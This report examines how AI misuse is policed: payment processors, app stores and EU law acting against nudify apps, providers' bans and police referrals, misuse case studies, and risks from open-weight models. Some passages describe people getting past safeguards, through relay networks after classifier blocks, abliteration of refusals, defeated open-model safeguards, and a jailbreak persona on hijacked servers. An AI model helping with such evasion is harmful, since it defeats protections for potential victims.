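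Licences work better against companies that have something to lose. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its own image generator, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

Filtering a model's training data may matter more. Stability AI removed adult images from the data for Stable Diffusion 2, and Civitai had only 186 explicit models based on it, compared with 37,075 based on the first version. The second version was also less popular overall, which exaggerates the difference, but the ratio of explicit to other models still fell from 0.49 to 0.20. Users can train the model to produce explicit images again, but this takes extra work.

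### Payment companies as enforcers

Payment companies can cut off a site's income, even though they never handle its models. Early in 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest and several fetishes under pressure from its payment processors. It still lost its card processor and announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The day before the pause, it banned all models and images of real people.

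Civitai's notice, *Policy Update* (2025), described the ban as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". This is unusually direct evidence that payment companies changed a site's rules, though Civitai acknowledged that new laws also played a part. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. In July, the rival site Tensor.Art temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also citing payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

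The main objection is that payment companies also suppress lawful material. Civitai's ban covered all depictions of real people, even those suitable for children. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock. Civitai's earlier ban on fetishes removed material that need not involve any real person. Fansly, a subscription site for adult-content creators, effectively banned content by furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*.

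Enforcement has also been inconsistent. Stripe cut off WishTender, a gift-list service popular with sex workers that didn't allow nudity. 404 Media reported that Stripe had been processing payments for Civitai and another AI image site despite its own ban on adult services. A processor has little reason to distinguish carefully between abuse and satire, because refusing both protects its reputation and costs it little. Governments that welcome the pressure on deepfake sites should therefore want processors to publish their rules and hear appeals. The pressure works only on sites that need card payments, and Civitai could fall back on cryptocurrency.

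Other suppliers can do more damage to a site than a card processor can. MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025 after a "critical service provider" withdrew, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other websites. They estimated how each site's deepfake section would have developed without either event by combining activity from sections without deepfakes.

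Activity rose above the estimate on all three. One forum gained an average of 737 posts a week, and a 4chan board for sexual requests gained about 3,300. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

The researchers conclude that users moved elsewhere rather than stopped. That probably explains part of the increase, but MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, so its former users can hardly account for all of it. The forum's activity also began to rise in March, before either event, and two of the three categories studied on another site showed no significant change. Better tools and growing demand may have contributed as much as the closure did.

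### The app stores

Apple and Google have more control than a model-hosting site because they review apps, sell advertising for them and take a share of what customers spend in them. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, found 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026). Apple removed 28, and Google removed or suspended several (People of Color in Tech, 2026).

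In April, about 40% of the apps that the watchdog's searches returned could show women nude or barely dressed, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Campaign for Accountability said the stores' search suggestions and advertisements were leading people to these apps. Apple and Google were therefore taking money to promote apps that their own rules prohibited.

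San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters in July over 13 apps. He cited California laws against helping to create deepfake nudes, and argued that the companies' app stores had processed illegal purchases after repeated warnings. Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026).

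Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes the most detailed test, from October. Investigators created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, searched each store for 14 terms, and tried the first 15 apps that appeared for each term, using AI-generated pictures of women. Both stores blocked the most obvious terms, such as "nudify", but phrases like "face swap" still led to nudify apps. The accounts could reach 135 of these apps in all. Parental controls didn't keep them out, partly because the stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

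The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals cover every use of the apps, and many people presumably use a face-swapping app to put themselves in a film scene. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) attributes the whole $3.9 billion to Apple and Google, but the stores take only a share of the apps' revenue.

Three days after the watchdog asked for comment, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden features. Google suspended apps and restricted more search terms. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in November researchers uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites, some of which looked like harmless tools until installed. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps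 were part of a network* (2026).

App review is a weak defence against apps that generate images on their makers' servers, because such an app can comply with the rules during review and change later without an update from the store. Running on outside servers also helps explain why some removed apps kept working on the watchdog's test phones. To catch such changes, Apple and Google would have to retest apps regularly after listing them, as the watchdog did with a few search terms and some artificial photos.

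### Grok and the EU ban

The problem extended beyond small developers. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began using its image editor to undress people in photos. Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to an updated version of the paper by Kamachee and colleagues. Critics pressed Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X, where many of the images appeared.

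Both stores were still offering Grok in December 2026, according to Sherman, a campaign director at the women's rights group UltraViolet. Removing it would have taken a general chatbot out of the stores along with an image editor, and people could still have used Grok on the web. xAI was better placed to fix the problem because it ran the model. But if a store removes an obscure app for something it tolerates in a famous one, the famous app's maker has little reason to change.

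The outrage helped produce a European ban, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). An amendment to the AI Act, in force since July, prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), nobody may put a system on the EU market to generate such material, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent its generation. The ban also covers deployers, the Act's term for those who use AI systems professionally.

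The requirement for safety measures matters most for general products like Grok, whose makers can say they never intended such images. Regulators will have to decide which measures are reasonable for an open-weight model if users can delete its filter. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone at home who makes a fake picture of a colleague would probably fall under national criminal law instead.

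The ban's requirements for distributors are less clear. An app store that lists another company's app doesn't obviously put the system on the market, but under the Digital Services Act it can become liable if it knows the app is illegal and leaves it up. A site hosting a LoRA adapter has a better defence, because the ban covers AI systems and an adapter does nothing until someone loads it into a model.

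## What providers do when they find misuse, and how well it works

A company that runs an AI model has more ways to respond to misuse than a hosting site or an app store, and it can also involve others, such as victims or the police.

### From a warning to a ban

A warning is the mildest response. OpenAI may warn ChatGPT users who ask for child sexual abuse material, suspend them temporarily, or remove them permanently if they keep asking, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). A warning suits the many cases where a flag turns out to be wrong, but it also alerts guilty customers that the company has noticed them.

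A provider can also slow an account down or block some of its requests. A fraudster whose request for a phishing email is blocked would get an error message and have to reword the request or go elsewhere. A block can prevent the harm, whereas a ban usually comes after the customer has received at least some of what they wanted.

If Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling Claude without permission or using it from an unsupported country, it can require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). This may take an honest customer five minutes, but it is much harder for a reseller with thousands of fake accounts, who would need thousands of documents.

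If a thief is using a customer's API key, closing the account would mainly punish the customer. The provider can instead revoke the key and tell its owner, who then creates a new one. This works only if the owner also fixes the leak. Anthropic found malware that stayed on victims' computers after a reset and sent the thieves each new login.

For serious breaches, OpenAI tries to revoke access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and watch for attempts to open new ones, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a reseller network's accounts and then act against the whole group, which it prefers to banning accounts one at a time. This gives the operator less chance to learn which accounts exposed the network, but some accounts may keep working during the investigation.

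### Telling victims, other companies and the courts

A single provider often sees only part of an operation. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to write messages for more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 real users, who had to buy in-app coins to keep talking. The studio used other companies' models to create profile pictures and suggest replies for its human staff. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, shared its findings with those companies, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded store review.

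Providers also learn about misuse from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The investigators knew about the station, and Anthropic could see the instructions its staff gave Claude.

Providers rarely sue, but a lawsuit can reach people and infrastructure that a ban can't. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen API keys to get around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI Service. The group had sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Two months later, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A judgment against people in so many countries may be hard to collect, so the seizure and the publicity were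 probably more useful to Microsoft than any damages would be.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and closed it. Some employees considered alerting Canadian police but concluded that the messages did not indicate an imminent risk, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026).

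On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old user killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to a nearby secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI's threshold for telling the police had been an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by the law professor Geist, 2026, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). On 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. OpenAI could now report a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it were discovered under the new rules.

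O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests at least some of the work came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have caught the case by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. Solomon later asked OpenAI to re-examine its earlier flags. According to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, he said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him this was already under way. OpenAI didn't confirm this to reporters.

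The ban had also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. OpenAI promised to improve that system and set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police.

Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits that month and 30 more in September, according to the lawyer 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. British Columbia's government then brought its own case in California, asking the court to make OpenAI repay public money spent after the attack and change how it handles violent conversations.

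The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that executives chose only to close the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it encouraged violent thinking. Nobody has yet proved in court how specific the conversations were or whether a police report would have prevented the attack.

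### When to call the police

정 points out that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may face more liability than one that never looks, because a court may decide that the company had taken control of the risk. That would give providers a reason to monitor less. A company that reports too readily may face privacy claims. A statutory duty could reduce both problems by defining what providers must report and protecting those that report in good faith. In Canada, the legal clinic CIPPIC has warned that merely restricting who can use chatbots would not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour.

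The strongest reason for a low threshold for referring users to the police is that people planning violence may never type out a complete plan. The main argument against it is that it would expose many harmless people to the police. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts with violent conversations, and ten of the users will attack someone. A strict rule might refer 200 accounts, including four of the attackers. A looser rule might refer 2,000, including eight. It would find four more attackers, but the police would also investigate 1,796 more people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the police respond to a referral, which could range from a phone call to an armed visit.

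OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said these referrals were "disrupting violent plots" but did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they concerned, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

OpenAI cited a case in which it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where the authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but if the lawyer is right about the missing replies,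 investigators had to judge the man's intent without seeing the full conversation.

Reviewers also need time to make these judgements. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. A more flexible threshold requires more judgement in each case, so it may worsen the backlog unless the company hires more reviewers.

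In some cases, OpenAI can contact someone other than the police. In July, it said it would notify parents if their teenager broke its rules on violence, provided the parents had linked their accounts to the teenager's (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). That could bring help sooner than a police referral.

OpenAI has much less discretion over child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report any it knows about. It sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The number of offenders is probably lower, since OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image.

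Police also request data from OpenAI. These requests rose sharply in the first half of 2026, though user growth may explain part of the increase.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account information without content | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content and one of the ten emergency requests.

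### A Russian espionage group

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they are not typical of misuse.

One group spied on Ukrainian and European governments and on companies that make drone components. Anthropic's evidence was consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The group used Claude at every stage, including to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it.

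Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, but did not disclose how it first noticed the hacking group or how long the group had been using Claude. The group had already taken email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic's action could not recover that data, but it could interrupt the automatic rewriting, at least until the group connected its tools to another model.

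### Criminals using stolen access

Anthropic also banned accounts connected with ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. During their break-ins, the criminals took Anthropic customers' API keys. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

The criminals could do a lot of damage in three weeks. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen login credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic alerted victims and worked with the authorities, which may have limited later extortion, but one technology company had already lost more than a terabyte of data.

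A French-speaking activist lasted even longer, using only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media for a month. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Stolen keys made both cases harder to stop because each ban or revocation removed only one source of access.

### Virus researchers behind a reseller

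In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Such work can help vaccine development, and Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. The plan to use a military research institute prompted a closer look.

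Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. It routed their requests through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, so investigators had little stored text to examine. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and warned other affected AI companies and governments.

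The operator returned within days. The platform then began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and its developers used Claude to write much of the code for this. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

In this case, the classifier did more than the ban because it blocked the original requests outright, while the ban only interrupted access. Anthropic found a similar pattern with a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on its stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, which mainly helped with data analysis and writing. Other companies' models could have provided the help that Claude didn't.

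### Mass copying of model outputs

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese AI companies of secretly distilling Claude on a large scale.

Anthropic looks for such campaigns using account metadata and classifiers trained to recognise attempts at copying. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, averaging about 1.6 million a day and peaking at nearly 3 million. It used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other.

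Anthropic has had some success by changing the product. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. Anthropic also reported that Fable's safeguards led another Chinese company, Zhipu, to give up trying to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. Zhipu's staff switched to copying an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they considered less protected.

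Model copying also differs from other misuse in who it harms. Anthropic argues that copied models can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards, which is a public concern, but it is also protecting its business from competitors. Its claims have some official support. The week Anthropic published its report, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of systematically copying American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

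### What counts of banned accounts can show

Case studies don't show whether misuse is becoming more common. Guru and colleagues tried to make a broader comparison using the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. More users were asking for help inside networks they had already broken into, and fewer were asking for help with phishing.

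Part of the rise may come from better detection, as the researchers acknowledge. They also included only accounts with enough detail to match to known attack techniques. A thief who asked for one convincing email and left might not qualify. The basic difficulty with any count of bans is that it combines two unknown numbers:

accounts banned = malicious accounts × share caught

If a provider bans 1,000 accounts in one year and 2,000 in the next, misuse may have doubled, or the provider may have become twice as good at finding it. A provider could estimate the share of misuse it catches by having testers stage misuse without telling the monitoring team, but the estimate would apply only to methods the testers thought of.

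Reports from other companies have similar limits. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to romance scams, fake law firms and Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). ChatGPT had refused to help one user plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that the same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert campaigns. Those status reports gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger operation, most of which it could not stop. Google's threat tracker on distillation, published earlier in 2026, describes only the attempts that Google noticed.

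Bans can also come too late to matter. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write rocket guidance software, but the group had already test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. By contrast, Anthropic caught a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before it attracted much of a real audience. The sites might never have found one anyway, since most of the influence campaigns Anthropic has discovered drew little or no genuine interest.

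### Whether outsiders can check the reports

Some critics don't believe the companies' accounts. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted a user of X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. The complaint is fair for the biological cases, because readers can't check what happened when Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and some of the viruses. Anthropic had reason to withhold them, since naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could put them in danger.

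Other cases are easier to check. Anthropic published internet addresses and domain names that security companies can compare with their own records. In July, Microsoft had independently described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributed to the Russian group. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of the attacks, but not necessarily its account of how the hackers used Claude, which only Anthropic could see in full.

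Companies may exaggerate threats to make their models look powerful or their safety teams look effective. But Anthropic also disclosed that a banned operator returned within days and that thieves used a customer's key for three weeks. It had little to gain from inventing those failures. An independent auditor could check companies' claims more reliably by examining a random sample of closed cases, including ones the company would rather not publish.

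### Wrongful suspensions

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud mistakenly suspended Railway, a company that runs other businesses' software and has about 3 million users. The suspension was part of an automated action against many accounts, and Google gave Railway no warning, according to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026).

Railway noticed the first failures at 22:10 UTC, and Google restored its account at 22:29. But the outage lasted about eight hours because the account's disks, machines and network connections each had to recover separately. Software that Railway ran on its own machines and on Amazon's cloud also became unreachable, because the system that directed traffic to it was on Google's cloud. Customers couldn't download their backups. Google gave no public explanation for the suspension, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing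 Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

Google's mistaken suspension of Railway's account shows how much damage a suspension can do when thousands of uninvolved people depend on the account. There is no evidence that AI misuse was involved, but providers use the same kind of suspension against misuse. Google fixed the error in under 20 minutes, which would be an excellent result for an appeal, but Railway's customers still lost a night's service. For a customer like Railway, a provider should try to call someone first or suspend only the suspicious part of the account.

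In another mistaken suspension in November, a developer called Noah lost access to a Google account while trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. This alarmed many developers, who concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI. Google said its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had suspended the account by mistake and that the suspension had "nothing to do with AI usage", according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026).

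Google also said that when people misuse Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them and then disables only the service they misused. This is a sensible limit, since someone who misuses a coding tool has not necessarily misused their email. However, other automated systems can still lock an entire account.

### Appeals

Noah got his account back within a day, but he had a post that millions of people had seen and a promise of help from a Google DeepMind employee. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form. Google says it will let more users recover their accounts by text message. This should help people whose accounts Google wrongly thinks are hijacked, but would be little use to someone it wrongly accuses of fraud.

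When a user appeals, OpenAI reviews the original decision. As in the first review, outside evidence such as a testing contract is likely to help more than rereading the conversation.

The share of successful appeals is a poor measure of how often a provider gets bans wrong. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 50 users appeal and five win. It has reversed 10% of the appealed bans but only 0.5% of all its bans. The true error rate could be much higher than either figure if innocent users didn't appeal or reviewers rejected good appeals.

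OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including the number of accounts it bans or its police referrals by country. OpenAI could estimate its error rate by having new reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and publish how many they would reverse.

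## Models run on private or scattered machines

When Anthropic bans a phishing fraudster, the fraudster loses access to Claude because Claude runs on machines that Anthropic or its partners control. If the fraudster instead runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own machine, no provider has an account to close or logs to search, and the developer can't switch off the copy. The model may still refuse to write phishing emails, but the fraudster can modify it so that it complies.

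### What people can run at home

The main limit on a home computer is memory, because it has to hold all the model's weights:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often release weights at 16 bits each. Many users compress them to 4 bits, which makes the model slightly less accurate but saves three-quarters of the memory. A model with 8 billion weights then takes up 4 gigabytes instead of 16 and fits on a gaming laptop. The examples in the table leave some room for the extra memory a model uses while running.

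| Hardware | Memory | A model that fits at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 | 6 GB | 8 billion weights (4 GB) |
| Desktop with an RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 24 billion weights (12 GB) |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 50 billion weights (25 GB) |
| Three data-centre H200s | 423 GB | 671 billion weights (336 GB) |

Nvidia launched the two desktop cards in early 2025 at $999 and $1,999. Running them costs little. A computer that draws 500 watts and writes 50 tokens a second can produce 300 phishing emails of 300 tokens each in half an hour, using about five cents' worth of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

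The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months. A fraudster using a home computer is further behind, because the strongest open models are too big for a gaming graphics card. The last row of the table is the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Renting three chips suitable for a model that size would cost $9 an hour at $3 each, but a rental company would then again have a customer record and could switch off the machine.

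### Removing a model's refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. That training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo it. This used to take time and expertise, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, but a method called "abliteration" has made it much easier. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024, so a fraudster can download one without having to do the altering. The number of listings doesn't show how many people use these models, or how many of those people want them for something worse than writing violent fiction.

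Developers and regulators can't solve the problem by choosing a different open model. *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (University of Waterloo, 2026) reports that the university's researchers, working with the non-profit FAR.AI, could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight language models they tested, which were among the most popular. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026) that removing a model's safeguards should ideally cost about as much as training the model, a standard that current open models are far from meeting.

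### Private servers open to the internet

Researchers can count the model servers that owners have left open to the internet, but not the models running on disconnected computers. Many of these servers use Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. If the owner opens it to the internet, anyone who finds it can use the model, because Ollama doesn't require a login.

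*Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelLABS with Censys, which scans the internet, found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half advertised support for tools, which let a model run code or operate other software. At least 201 used standard instructions to ignore safeguards. The researchers could read the operators' instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm, according to Carrier Management (2026).

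Other surveys give very different totals because they count different things.

| Survey | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Academic scan, published May 2025 | Public model services using 15 kinds of software | 320,102 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys, over 293 days | Ollama hosts | 175,108 |
| Censys, July 2026 | Servers exposing any AI-related software | 267,915 |
| Rapid7, 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

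The first total comes from *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025). Hinton (2026) reported in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* that Censys's July figure was 63% higher than nine months earlier, but 113,926 of those servers ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, so the rise is weak evidence about private models. Rapid7's total is small partly because it covers a single day. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it counted (55%), according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*. The signs included models that the owners had apparently not installed.

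Most of these servers probably belong to hobbyists, companies and universities that misconfigured them. A careful criminal's computer would not appear in the surveys.

Some exposed servers still have a provider that could act. SentinelLABS found that 32% of the hosts it studied were on the largest cloud platforms, which can warn a customer or disconnect the machine. Another 32% were on home and telecom networks, where security teams often have no contractual or legal authority to intervene. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network for about 16%.

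### Misuse of other people's servers

Security companies study who uses open servers by setting up decoys that look like badly configured ones. Vectoral, which sells fraud detection, launched 14 in late October 2026. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses (Lenhard, 2026, *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*). About three-quarters of the requests only checked details such as which models were available. Only around 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, asked a model to write anything, so counting every visitor as a misuser would greatly exaggerate the problem.

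A few visitors had clearer aims. Between March and May 2026, decoys run by another security company caught three operators using the models for hacking-related work, according to Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent*. Two were running automated tools for breaking into computer systems. The third had given an AI agent a persona meant to stop it from refusing requests. In June, Sysdig documented a similar case of an attacker using a stranger's Ollama server to power a hacking tool. The server had no usage limit and was free to use, so the attacker could make hundreds of requests at the owner's expense.

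The owner of a hijacked server could in principle log the requests and cut off the intruder, as a model service would. But an owner who didn't notice that the server was open to the internet is unlikely to be checking its traffic for fraud.

### Splitting work across several clouds

A developer that wants to avoid a reporting threshold for large training runs might split the work among several cloud accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could probably detect this.

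In their scheme, each cloud company sorts its large jobs into training, possible training and other work, based on the amount of computation, its speed and the traffic between machines. The company treats doubtful cases as possible training, because they consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection. If the legal threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, they suggest examining jobs of about 10<sup>24</sup> operations or more. A job of that size would take about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s running at top speed, which would cost more than $800,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

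The cloud companies then share these records with each other or with a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of names. Someone adds up the operations from jobs that a customer ran one after another, and from any simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. Suppose a developer buys 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations from each of three clouds. Each company would see an identified customer, a very large bill and signs of training, but a total well below the threshold. The combined total of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would trigger an inspection.

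This depends on each company classifying its own jobs correctly. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that was right 98.2% of the time, which suggests that this is realistic. Sharing the records is harder because, as Seferis and Fist acknowledge, it would require cooperation between jurisdictions such as the United States, the EU and China. Identity checks also have to work, since nobody can add up a customer's jobs without knowing that they belong to the same customer.

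Seferis and Fist would consider the scheme a success if it forced an evader to spend three years or more training a model that normally takes months, because the model would be out of date by then. They say the scheme would fail if developers learned to train a leading model in separate parts that exchange almost no data. The experiments they cited had used only four servers with eight chips each, but researchers have since trained much larger models over the internet.

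### Training over distant machines

Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates after every batch of text, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Over a typical home connection, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps before sending a compressed update.

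*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. A large company can link its own data centres, in which case a regulator can still question one company and inspect several big buildings. Or many volunteers can pool their computers with no central organisation in charge.

The table shows the main runs of the second kind. The last column uses the standard estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

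| Model | Weights | Training text | Who could join | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved participants | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with suitable chips | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | Anyone | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

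The largest is Covenant-72B, trained with participants who could join and leave freely (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). A scoring system tested their updates on small samples of text and chose which to use. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard tests, slightly better on some and worse on others. That is impressive for a volunteer project, though Llama 2 was released in 2023.

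Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* (2026), is much smaller but closer to the popular idea of scattered computing. The 330 machines that trained it mostly used consumer graphics cards and ordinary internet connections. Training took 40 days and was 63% as efficient as a comparable run on H100s in one place.

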